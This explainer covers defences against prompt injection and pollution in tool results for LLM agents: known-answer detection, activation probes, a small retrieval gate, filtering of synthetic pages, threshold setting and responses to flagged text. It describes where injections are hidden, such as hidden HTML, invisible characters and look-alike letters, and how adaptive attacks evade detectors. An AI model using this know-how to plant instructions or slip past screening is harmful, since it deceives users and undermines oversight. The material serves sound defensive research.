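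flag x if k does not appear in g(d + x)

An ordinary model may miss an injection by resisting it and outputting the key, or raise a false alarm by losing the key in a long harmless text. DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, trains the detection model to be easier to hijack, so that injections more often stop it from outputting the key. Hijacking the detection model does no direct damage, because it has no tools and the screen only searches its output for the key.

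The training is a minimax problem, which means that it minimises the detector's loss against the worst attack that the defender can construct. Let L(target, output) be small when a model's output is close to the target. Let f be the agent's model, t the user's instruction, x′ a text with an injection in it and y the output the attacker wants. The training then looks for the detection model g that solves

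min over g of { average of max over x′ of [ −L(k, g(d + x′)) − α L(y, f(t + x′)) ] + β · average of L(k, g(d + x)) }

The maximum represents the attacker, who wants a text that makes the agent's model produce y while the detector still outputs the key. The minimum represents the defender, who wants the detector to omit the key on such texts and, through the last term, to output it on clean ones. The constants α and β balance these aims, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

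Nobody can solve this exactly, so the training alternates between the attacks and the detector. In each round, a search program adjusts the attack texts to fool the current detector, and then ordinary training updates the detector on the new attacks and on clean texts. Three rounds were enough, and they took about three hours on one graphics card, or $0.90 of rented computing.

In the reported tests, which covered seven text-processing tasks such as spam detection and summarising, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks from nine published methods. It did about as well against attacks designed to evade it, except when the user's task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). It missed 87% of those attacks. In that case the attacker can doctor the text so that the model answers the user's own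 question wrongly, without adding a new instruction. The model then has no competing instruction to stop it repeating the key, so the attack goes undetected.

Results on agents are much weaker. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, which favours their own system, DataSentinel reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 22% to 13% or 14%, depending on the attack. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, it cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 99% to 42%. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) reduced the detection rate of known-answer detection to as low as 1.5%.

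### Reading the model's activations

An operator who runs the agent's model on their own machines can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a text. A detector can score these before the model writes anything. This adds little computing because the model has to process the text anyway, but it is impossible with a model available only through a company's interface.

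*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested whether such detectors track the presence of an injection or its success. The study adapted five methods to a common format and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each:

- PIShield trains a simple classifier to tell clean prompts from injected ones by the activations at the prompt's last token.
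- The Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model could go on to say, and the study looked for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction.
- An exposure probe by Dong and colleagues is a simple classifier trained to tell whether the agent has just met an injection in a tool result.
- The role probe comes from the work of Ye and colleagues on role confusion. Here it measures how closely the outside text resembles a system message inside the model.

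Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The study calculated AUROC separately for attacks that the model obeyed and attacks that failed.

| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, failed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
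| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens detect the presence of an injection. On both models they were better at spotting attacks that failed, probably because a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so to resist. The other three methods were better at spotting attacks that succeeded. Attention Tracker did best at this, which makes sense because a model has to draw on the planted text to follow it.

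An operator should therefore ask for a detector's score on the attacks that did damage as well as its overall score. On Qwen, PIShield scored 0.793 overall but only 0.637 on those attacks. A model that recognises an injection may also fail to act on it. The study cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 steps where an agent had met an injection and their probe had flagged it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

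The evidence comes from two fairly small models and one prompt format, and adapting the methods may have changed how well each one works. The Jacobian lens also used activations from the model's response, so in this form it could not block a response before it began. Activation detectors can also learn shortcuts. The paper mentions another study in which the length, position or visual appearance of the injected text could explain a probe's near-perfect score.

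### What a check costs

The developers of these detectors measured their speed on different hardware, so only the large gaps in the table mean much.

| Detector | What it reads | When it can step in | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | The text | Before the agent's model reads it | 15 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, small and large | The text, in pieces | Before the agent's model reads it | 19 ms and 92 ms per piece |
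| GPT-4o as judge | The text | Before the agent's model reads it | 7.9 s |
| DataSentinel | The text | Before the agent's model reads it | 1.6 s |
| AgentWatcher | Task, excerpts and proposed action | After the model proposes an action | 8.2 s |
| Activation detectors | The model's internal state | Usually before the model responds | Little beyond the model's own run |

Screening a task's 200 short tool results would take about 18 seconds with the larger Prompt Guard 2, and 27 minutes with AgentWatcher if it checked every step. DataSentinel's time falls to 0.7 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter detection model, which was almost as accurate in its developers' tests.

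### A small gate tested on web pages

In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters that falls between a classifier and a judge. It takes a text and a set of questions with fixed answers, and returns a score for each answer without writing text. One question was whether the page instructs an AI. Another concerned pollution, which they tested in a separate experiment.

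The researchers turned 1,000 public Reddit threads into forum-style web pages and matched each to a question. They also made a copy of each page with a harmless instruction planted in one of nine places, such as an instruction to insert a marker phrase or switch language. A search program fetched the five best passages for each question, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered from them. The search returned the copy with the planted instruction for 986 of the questions, and the success rates are based on those.

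When the only defence was a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the passages, 275 attacks (27.9%) succeeded. Ghadamyari and Habibi then added mitigations from earlier research, which strip hidden elements from the page, normalise unusual characters and ask the model to cite a source for each sentence. With these in place, 134 attacks (13.6%) succeeded. Adding Kev to drop any passage scoring above 0.5 reduced that to 56 (5.7%).

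The gate took 76 milliseconds per passage. It wrongly dropped 4 of 186 (2.2%) harmless pages containing instructions for human readers. Those pages came from only eight templates, so the rate on real manuals could be quite different. Answers to ordinary questions stayed about as relevant as before.

The average of 5.7% hides large differences between the hiding places:

| Where the instruction was | Prompt warning only | With mitigations | With mitigations and gate |
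|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 43% | 42% | 25% |
| Code block | 25% | 23% | 9% |
| Look-alike letters | 20% | 18% | 9% |
| Text split by invisible characters | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Five kinds of hidden element or attribute | 26–38% | 0% | 0–1% |

Stripping hidden elements had already defeated five of the nine variants, which lowers the average success rate. An attacker who wrote the instruction in visible text still succeeded a quarter of the time, even with every defence on. The gate also needs the mitigations, because on its own at the same threshold it left a success rate of 16.8%, higher than the rate with the mitigations alone.

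A larger judge, Llama-3.3-70B, caught far more attacks than Kev and cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, but it wrongly dropped 18.3% of the harmless instruction pages. It took 1.15 seconds per passage and cost about ten times as much as Kev. Lowering Kev's threshold to 0.35 gave an attack success rate of 2.9% and flagged 27.4% of the harmless pages, both worse than the larger judge's results. Kev's advantages are its speed and its low false-positive rate at the higher threshold.

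The judge's false alarms hardly affected the answers in this experiment, because few of the questions depended on pages full of instructions. They would cause much more trouble for a coding agent that regularly reads installation guides. Adjusting the judge's threshold would probably help little, since Ghadamyari and Habibi found that between 95% and 99% of the scores from their strong judges were exactly 0 or 1. The attacks also affected the 70B judge itself, which repeated the marker phrase from the planted instruction in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages.

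These tests measured a model's written answers, and an agent with tools may behave differently. A bigger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was no safer and followed 57.4% of the attacks when it wrote the answers itself. Both models are well behind current ones. The study also tested an attacker who could see the gate's scores.

### Raw HTML and normalised text

Kev separated attacks from other passages better when given a page's HTML source (AUROC 0.94) than when given its plain text (0.87), and the other gates that worked at all showed the same pattern. The plain text still included the words from hidden elements and image descriptions, so HTML probably worked better because it also shows where those words were. An instruction to an AI is much more suspicious inside an invisible element than in a visible paragraph.

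Ghadamyari and Habibi also suggest that the gate may have done better with HTML because it received more of the page. The HTML input could run to 8,000 characters, while the text input was a single passage of up to 512 words. The practical gain was also smaller than you would expect from the AUROC. With the gate alone at a threshold of 0.5, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time with HTML and 19.4% with text.

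Many tools that fetch web pages convert them to text before returning them, so a result screen often never receives the HTML. To get the benefit, an operator has to run the gate inside the fetching tool or have the tool pass the original HTML to the screen along with the text.

Normalisation made one of the nine variants more successful. This variant put invisible characters between the letters of the instruction, which garbled it for the answering model too, and only 1 of 109 such attacks succeeded without the mitigations. Normalisation removed the invisible characters and made the instruction readable again, and 35 of the 109 then succeeded. The study that proposed the mitigations found that normalisation helped against this variant, so the effect may depend on the model or the exact characters.

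The cleaning step is still worth keeping because it also lets a detector read disguised text. But a screen that checks only the original page may pass a garbled instruction that cleaning then repairs. The screen should check both the original page and the exact text the agent's model will receive.

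## Finding pollution

Researchers use the word "pollution" for several problems. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) applies it to errors in a model's earlier replies that carry over into later ones, and gives examples even from GPT-5.2. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, apply it to AI-written pages that crowd out other search results. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites the writer Breunig, who uses "context rot" as an umbrella term that includes "poisoning", when an agent accepts an error as fact and builds on it, and "clash", when parts of the context contradict each other. A product that claims to detect pollution may check for only one of these problems.

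No single detector catches every way a tool result can make an agent's work worse. The kinds of pollution below need different checks, and each check misses different cases.

| Kind of pollution | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Too much output | Size limit, list of permitted fields, removal of repeats | Whether the agent needed the part that was cut |
| Irrelevant output | Relevance score | Relevant text that is false, and text that only matters for a later step |
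| Stale or contradictory output | Dates, version numbers, comparison with earlier results | Old facts on a recently saved page |
| Synthetic pages written to rank or mislead | Classifier for filler and engineered text | Wrong facts in plain, competent prose |
| False values planted on purpose | Comparison with a second source | An error that both sources share |

### Too much output

Business software often returns far more than an agent needs. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on expense reports in Microsoft Dynamics 365, where one tool response can contain 500 to 3,000 tokens of field values, metadata and system state. Over 15 to 30 calls, the history can grow to 150,000 tokens or more. Search agents have the same problem. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results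 made up over 85% of the context by the end of a task.

Context length can change an agent's behavior well before it reaches the model's limit. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three benchmarks and found that a long context made them give up or answer too early.

The simplest check is a size limit, which cuts or rejects any result above a set number of tokens. But if a long test log reports the failure in its last line, cutting the log after 10,000 tokens removes the line the agent needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts truncation by the harness as a separate type of failure. It advises developers to find the first step that went wrong in a failed run, because the token count alone doesn't reveal the cause. It also recommends testing on realistic runs, since a prompt that starts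 short can grow past the length at which performance drops.

The right limit also depends on the model. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained separate programs to manage the context of four agents. The programs for the stronger agents kept more of the original text, while those for the weaker agents compressed it in nearly every round. A limit that suits one model may therefore cut too much text for a stronger successor.

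For structured output, a field check is more precise. The operator lists the fields the agent needs from each tool, and the screen drops the rest. It can also check that each value has the right type and falls within a plausible range, such as that a closing time is a valid time. This catches broken output with little computation, but "18:00" passes even if the recycling depot closes at four. Dropping whole fields is safer than compressing the text inside them. Lodha and colleagues warn that compression methods that delete individual tokens can corrupt names and balances that the agent must read exactly.

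Repeated results also add bulk. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 search runs and found that repeated documents took up a growing share of the results as a run went on. Most of the documents an agent had opened came back in later searches. *CORE* (2026) substitutes short references for snippets the agent has already received. A reference only helps while the agent can still access the original, so a harness that deletes old results needs a way to fetch them again.

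### Irrelevant output

A relevance detector scores each passage against a question and drops those with low scores. The score can come from a language model or from a formula such as BM25, which counts how many of the question's words a passage contains and gives rare words more weight.

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) measured how much irrelevant search results hurt agent systems. They replaced the search tool in twelve systems with a generator that wrote one document per query and could make it irrelevant, false or disreputable-looking. They tested each system on 400 questions under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

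When every document was irrelevant, all twelve systems gave far fewer correct answers, but they failed in different ways. Search-R1, a small open search agent, gave wrong answers in 79.2% of runs, up from 19.5% with good documents. The systems built on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they had used all 100 of their tool calls, which can be expensive.

A poor filter can be worse than no filter. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to remove irrelevant text from search results. Without special training, the filter lowered the success rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. After training, the success rate was higher with the filter than with the full text.

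A page the agent needs can also get a low relevance score when a task has several steps. Suppose a user asks when the depot that accepts car batteries is open. The agent first needs a page listing what each depot accepts, which may not mention opening hours. Scoring passages against the agent's current search query as well as the user's request reduces this problem. An attacker can also raise a page's score by copying the words of a likely question. Ghadamyari and Habibi put 1,000 such pages into the collection they used for their injection tests.

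### Stale and contradictory output

Some results are accurate when they arrive but become misleading later. Lodha and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5 split hotel bills into 4 to 23 entries. An attempt counted as complete only if the unallocated amount reached exactly zero. They ran 50 bills five times under each of three policies for keeping old tool results. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

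| Tool results kept | Bills completed | Tokens (millions) | Failures from stale data | Failures from stopping early | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.0% | 1.48 | 34 | 9 | 73 |
| Last five calls | 79.0% | 0.54 | 6 | 18 | 53 |
| Last five calls and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 21 |

With the full history, the agent often acted on an old snapshot of the form. Deleting old results removed most of these errors, but the agent then stopped early twice as often, apparently because it had lost track of how much of the bill was left. Adding a short summary of the deleted calls largely fixed the early stopping.

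The benefit of the summary is well supported, but the benefit of deletion alone is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the first two policies overlap slightly. The same ranking held for travel bills and for meals and gifts. The experiment changed both the length and the age of the context, so it cannot fully separate their effects. Still, when the agent kept only the last five calls, failures from stale data fell by 28, more than the drop of 20 in total failures.

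Summarising old results may not be worthwhile everywhere. *The Complexity Trap* compared summarising them with leaving them out, in coding agents with five model configurations, and found that leaving them out was just as efficient.

Deleting old results can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced every search result more than five turns old with a placeholder, and tested models with between 4 billion and 284 billion parameters. On one set of difficult search questions, Qwen3.5-35B with a strong search tool improved from 62.9% to 74.6%, but made about 53 more tool calls per question. On the GAIA benchmark, which used the live web, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The gains were largest when the search tool found good evidence but the model could not yet pick it out from the noise. They mostly disappeared when the model could already pick it out, because deletion then removed evidence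 it would have used.

The two studies probably also differ because of what the old results contained. Each new view of an expense form replaces the one before it, but a web page fetched ten steps ago is usually as accurate as it was then. Zhang and colleagues call a result "stale" based only on its age, and acknowledge that it may become useful again.

A version check is therefore better than an age limit where the data allows it. The harness records which form, file or database row each result describes, and its version number or time. When a newer result for the same object arrives, the harness can mark the old one as superseded. Adding a note to the new result may use fewer resources than changing text already in the context.

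Web pages rarely have reliable version information. Their dates often show when someone last saved the page, not when anyone last checked the facts. If a volunteer corrects a typo on the depot's wiki page, the page will show today's date even though the opening hours are from last winter.

Searching for a known outdated or false value is unreliable too, because corrections repeat it. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts in agents' contexts and compared a keyword detector with a language-model judge. Measured against the judge, the keyword detector had a false-positive rate of 83% on these facts. It flagged answers such as "NOT Lyon, but Paris" because they contained the false value, "Lyon".

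### Synthetic pages

Yu and colleagues studied what happens when AI-written pages fill the pool of documents a search engine chooses from. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with reference answers, and used Google to gather ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per question, each merging several of the originals. It was told to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals.

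With all 20 pages added, two thirds of the pool was synthetic. When BM25 ranked the results, 81% of the top ten and 87% of the pages cited in the final answers were synthetic. When a language model ranked them, the figures were 80% and 82%.

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language-model ranker. The new pages were polished rewrites of real content, and a judging model rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the results had become less independent. If ten pages are rewrites of the same two articles, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, and an error in one article can appear in many of them.

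In a second test, the synthetic pages were deliberately harmful. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. When two thirds of the pool was synthetic, these pages made up 19% of the top-ten results under BM25 and almost none under the language-model ranker. The answering model cited very few of them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only to 65.6%.

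Ghadamyari and Habibi adapted this clickbait test and got a much worse result. They used 200 MS MARCO questions, each with ten original passages and up to 20 clickbait documents written by Mistral Small 24B, another open model. BM25 ranked the documents, and an 8-billion-parameter model answered from the top ten. Kev, the small decision model from their injection experiment, scored each document on whether it was filler or designed to mislead, and the filter dropped any that scored above 0.5.

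| What Kev filtered | Accuracy, pool one third synthetic | Accuracy, pool two thirds synthetic | Synthetic share of what the answering model received, pool two thirds synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 28% | 91.8% |
| Only the top ten | 78% | 23% | 2.5% |
| The whole pool, before ranking | 84% | 83% | 0.5% |

Accuracy was 84% with no synthetic documents. Filtering the whole pool kept it within one percentage point of that, while filtering only the top ten was no better than not filtering.

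Kev removed nearly all the clickbait whether it ran before or after BM25 ranked the documents. Filtering after ranking still worked poorly because clickbait had already taken about 92% of the top ten, leaving an average of 0.8 original documents per question. Kev could remove the other nine or so documents but not replace them. The remaining originals were still in the pool, ranked below the clickbait, so when Kev checked all 30 documents first, BM25 could fill the top ten from the originals. Filtering only the top ten worked better when a third of the pool was synthetic, because about five originals had made it into the top ten.

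Filtering the whole pool takes three checks for every document delivered. At the 76 milliseconds per passage that Kev took in the injection experiment, 30 checks would take about 2.3 seconds if they ran one after another. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the synthetic share from 0.5% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy from 83% to 73%.

This is a problem for a result screen, which normally receives a search tool's output after the tool has chosen its top ten. An operator can request 30 results and cut them to ten after filtering, or run the filter inside the search tool. For an organisation's own document collection, Yu and colleagues recommend filtering documents before they enter the index. With a public search engine, even 30 results may be mostly synthetic. The screen should then give the agent the number of documents left, so the agent can search again or report that it lacks evidence.

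Ghadamyari and Habibi attribute the stable accuracy in Yu and colleagues' study to the polished rewrites staying factual. That fits the first of Yu and colleagues' tests but not the second, where accuracy held up fairly well even though the pages were misleading. In the second test, few of the harmful pages reached the top ten, and the answering model ignored most of those that did. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, clickbait made up 92% of the top ten and 92% of the citations. The two studies used different models to write the documents and to answer the questions, which may account for much of the difference in their results.

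Kev separated this clickbait from real passages well, scoring 96% of the clickbait above 0.7 but only 1.2% of the originals. However, one model wrote all the clickbait from one set of prompts, so Kev may have been detecting a style of writing that a false page in plain prose might not have.

### False values planted on purpose

Suppose a rival changes the depot's closing time on the wiki from 16:00 to 18:00. The page is still short, recent, relevant and competently written, and the new time is in the correct format. A detector that reads only the page can't catch a plausible false value like this, because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

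Agents are also worse at rejecting false documents than irrelevant ones. In the DeepStress experiment, DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every document was irrelevant and 59.1% when every document was false. People who checked a sample of the documents against supporting evidence were more likely to reject an accurate document than to accept a false one. They were wrong in 13 of 69 judgements of accurate documents and 1 of 31 judgements of false ones.

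A model's own knowledge sometimes protects it from false documents. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of one set of general-knowledge questions correctly. But accuracy dropped almost to zero for every system on questions too recent or obscure for the models to know the answers. An agent that looks up a company's invoices or a depot's opening hours faces this second kind of question.

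The remaining check is to compare the result with a second source. A screen can extract the closing time from the wiki, fetch the town council's page and compare the two. This works only if the sources are independent. In the DeepStress runs where half the documents were false, the true ones drew on the same evidence, while nothing made the false ones agree with each other, so an agent that searched several times could look for the claim that kept recurring. But an attacker can plant the same false value on several sites, and automatic rewrites can spread an error without any attacker.

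A comparison can show that two sources disagree, but not which one is right, so the gate should pass on both values with their origins or ask a person. Each comparison requires another lookup, so it makes sense to compare only values that an important action depends on, such as a payment amount or an account number. Some values, such as a note that exists only in one customer's record, have no second source to compare with.

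Developers should not assume that an agent will make these comparisons unprompted. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) used GPT-5 to build artificial websites with plausible false claims, including invented figures and study names. Other articles on the sites contained the truth, and a comparison with human participants confirmed that the tasks could be solved. The agents failed because they did not search enough or reconcile the conflicting sources.

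The comparison should run in a separate context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) found that pollution is "contagious", and its design hides the assistant's earlier replies from the model that repairs the context. Wang's experiments, which covered planted preferences and instructions as well as false facts, also support this. When models reviewed their own answers in the same context, the change in contaminated answers ranged from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase. A check in a separate context reduced contaminated answers by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

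Errors also build up when agents pass work to one another. In Wang's test of a four-stage pipeline, the contamination rate rose from 40% to 75%, which is a reason to check results at each handover. The median reduction of 36.5% leaves most of the contamination in place, so an operator also has to limit what an unverified value can affect, as described below.

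## Choosing a threshold and acting on the verdict

Suppose an organisation's agents receive 10,000 tool results a day, and ten of them contain injections. A detector with a 70% detection rate catches seven. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless results. Only 7 of the roughly 107 alarms, about 6.5%, are real.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

If b is the share of results that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

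share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Raising the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are real injections. If the detector caught all ten injections, that share would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 41%, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless text.

Injections on the open web seem to be much rarer than one in a thousand. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The true number is higher, since a phrase search misses injections worded differently. At one in 124,000, the detector above would catch one injection every 18 days and raise about 1,800 false alarms in the meantime.

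The search had the same problem. More than half of the 20,350 pages its phrases matched were harmless, even though the false matches made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the pages searched. Google also reports an overwhelming number of false positives from a scan of public web pages. Many were research papers, educational posts and security articles about injections.

These figures describe the web at large, not a mailbox targeted by an attacker. A single attacker can send a company a hundred emails in a day, so an operator should estimate b separately for each source and expect it to change.

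Whether 6.5% is acceptable depends on how much it costs to check an alarm. If a person can check one for $1, the 107 alarms cost $107 a day, or about $15 for each injection caught. That is cheap if the agent can make payments. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, each injection caught would cost about $1,800, and a reviewer who had seen about 1,800 false alarms in a row might well dismiss the real one.

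### From flagged results to blocked tasks

If one flagged result is enough to stop a task, false alarms add up over its length. A harmless task with n results meets at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with 20 results has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task with 200 results has an 87% chance. To keep that chance at 5%, the false-positive rate must be about 0.26% for 20 results and 0.026% for 200.

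The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and that every task has the same number of results. We can check this against Liu's measurements on AgentDojo, which come from replaying the benchmark's correct tool calls without any attack. The 97 tasks produced 339 harmless results, an average of 3.5 per task. The counts below are calculated from the rates Liu reports for five of the fifteen detectors.

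| Detector | Results flagged (of 339) | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 12 (3.5%) | 12% | 12 (12.4%) |
| Prismor | 22 (6.5%) | 21% | 17 (17.5%) |
| ProtectAI v2 | 102 (30.1%) | 71% | 67 (69.1%) |
| PIGuard | 100 (29.5%) | 71% | 58 (59.8%) |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 108 (31.9%) | 74% | 52 (53.6%) |

The prediction is close for the two ProtectAI models but much too high for Prompt Guard 1, because its alarms cluster in the same tasks. It flagged six more results than ProtectAI v2, but its alarms fell in 15 fewer tasks. Once an alarm has stopped a task, another alarm in that task does no further damage. Clusters are likely when a task's results come from the same tool in the same format, since a detector triggered by the format will flag several of them.

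Uneven task lengths lower the figure too. At a false-positive rate of 30%, a task with one result has a 30% chance of a false alarm and a task with six has an 88% chance. The average of the two is 59%, whereas the formula gives 71% for a task of average length. The formula is reasonable for planning, but it usually overestimates.

### Setting the threshold

Ghadamyari and Habibi advise operators to set the threshold by the false-positive rate they can tolerate, which the blocked-task formula gives. If an operator accepts false alarms in 5% of tasks with 20 results each, the detector may wrongly flag about 0.26% of harmless results. The operator runs the detector on 4,000 harmless results from the agent's own tools and sorts the scores. About ten results may exceed the threshold, so the operator sets it at the eleventh-highest score.

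A few hundred harmless results are too few to confirm a low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of N harmless results, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. The best detector in Liu's study flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo results, which is compatible with a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, 16% of tasks with 20 results would have at least one false alarm. Liu also chose the strict thresholds on the same harmless results used to evaluate them, which favours the detectors. An operator should check the chosen threshold on results that weren't used to choose it.

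Lowering the threshold can be a bad trade-off when attacks are rare. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's web-page test, lowering Kev's threshold to 0.35 cut the attack success rate from 5.7% to 2.9% but raised the false-positive rate on harmless pages containing instructions for people from 2.2% to 27.4%. Suppose a day's 10,000 results include ten injections and 500 of these harmless pages. The lower threshold would prevent one more successful attack about every four days but drop 126 more harmless pages every day.

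Detectors with similar false-positive rates can do different amounts of damage. Laya, another small decision model in the study, wrongly dropped 19.9% of the instruction pages, and the 70-billion-parameter judge wrongly dropped 18.3%. With the mitigations alone, 85.6% of answers to ordinary questions addressed the question. Adding Laya lowered this to 73.7%, while adding the judge raised it slightly to 86.6%. The judge dropped 22% of the passages retrieved for those questions, but 98% of what it dropped was pages built to outrank the real answers. An operator should therefore also compare how many tasks are completed at each candidate threshold.

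A screen can use two thresholds, with a milder response to scores that fall between them. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's design, a passage with a middling injection score is kept, but the model must cite a source for every sentence of its answer, and nothing checks those citations. The mitigations already included an instruction to cite sources in every answer, so the middle band made no difference to the main result, and its value is unclear.

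Sending flagged results to a slower, more accurate detector is probably a better use of a second stage. Suppose that detector catches 90% of the injections it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts. It would cut the day's 107 alarms to about six real and five false, and it would run 107 times instead of 10,000. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a text that misleads one detector is more likely to mislead another.

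### What to do with a flagged result

| Response | If the text was harmless | If the text was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and log it | Nothing lost | The agent reads all of it, and the log helps only afterwards |
| Pass with a warning | Little lost, though the agent may ignore useful text | The agent still reads it and may obey |
| Redact the flagged part | The task fails if it needed that part | Anything outside the redacted part gets through |
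| Extract only the expected fields | The agent loses details nobody thought to ask for | A false value in the right format gets through |
| Hold in quarantine | The task waits until someone releases the text | The text stays out unless someone releases it by mistake |
| Return an error | The agent must do without the result or look elsewhere | The text stays out, but the agent may turn to a worse source |
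| Stop and ask a person | Delay and staff time | The outcome depends on how carefully the person looks |

If a detector wrongly returns "clean", the result passes no matter which of these responses the operator has chosen for flagged text. Field extraction is an exception if the screen applies it to every result, because then it doesn't depend on the verdict.

A warning adds little overhead but gives weak protection. Google describes two ways to mark text as untrusted. Wrapping the text in special tags adds few tokens, but Google considers this appropriate only for low risks, because an attacker may guess the closing tag and include it in the text. Encoding the text in Base64 prevents that but makes it about 33% longer. GitHub Next's *Canary*, which describes a screening tool from GitHub's research group, raises the more basic objection that a warning is itself an instruction in the same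 context as the text it warns about, and a long or persuasive text can override it.

Redaction suits private data with clear boundaries. *Guardrails*, the documentation for LangChain, a common framework for building agents, lists four options: a labelled placeholder, a partial mask that leaves the last digits visible, a hash, and an error that blocks the text. Hashing gives the same value the same code each time, so the agent can tell that two records belong to one customer without seeing the customer's email address. Unless the hash uses a secret key, an outsider could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. By default, LangChain checks user messages but not tool results.

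For injections, Google advises returning an error so that the agent never reads the text. OpenAI's *Quickstart* guide to its Guardrails library describes the same response as the default for tool violations. The library rejects only the offending output, and the agent continues and can explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the run. The error message should give the source and the reason but not quote the flagged text, because quoting it would deliver the injection anyway.

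A request for a person's decision should include the flagged passage, where it came from and what the agent was trying to do, because "injection detected" alone isn't enough to decide on. The harness must also save the task's state, as LangChain's approval step does, so the agent can resume when the answer arrives.

### Extracting only the expected fields

A contact lookup may return a phone number, a postal address and free-text comments when the agent needs only an email address. The comments are a convenient place for an injection. The previous section described a fixed list of permitted fields for each tool. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, had a language model write the list afresh for each call:

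1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a prompt asks the model what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. For example, a date should have the form YYYY-MM-DD, and an age should lie between 0 and 120.
2. After the tool returns, the model receives the result and these specifications, and extracts the smallest set of data that the next step needs.
3. The agent receives the extracted data in place of the original result.

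This doesn't help when the user wants an email summarized, because the agent needs the whole body. For such cases, Yu, Cheng and Liu added a trigger check, which gives the model the text and detects any attempt to call a tool. If there is one, the screen either rejects the text or has the model remove the part that caused the call.

They tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open models. The attack figures below are for the strongest of three fixed attacks.

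| Agent's model | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | Extraction only | Extraction and trigger check | Attack success: no defence | Extraction and trigger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Together, the two steps stopped nearly every attack, but they cut the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed almost in half. The trigger check often mistook ordinary data for an attack and deleted it, especially with models that reason at greater length. Extraction improved with stronger reasoning. When Qwen3-32B could also use the full conversation while extracting, it completed 72.2% of tasks, though the same change made the other two models worse. Current models would probably lose fewer tasks, but extraction without the trigger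 check still looks like the better default for structured results.

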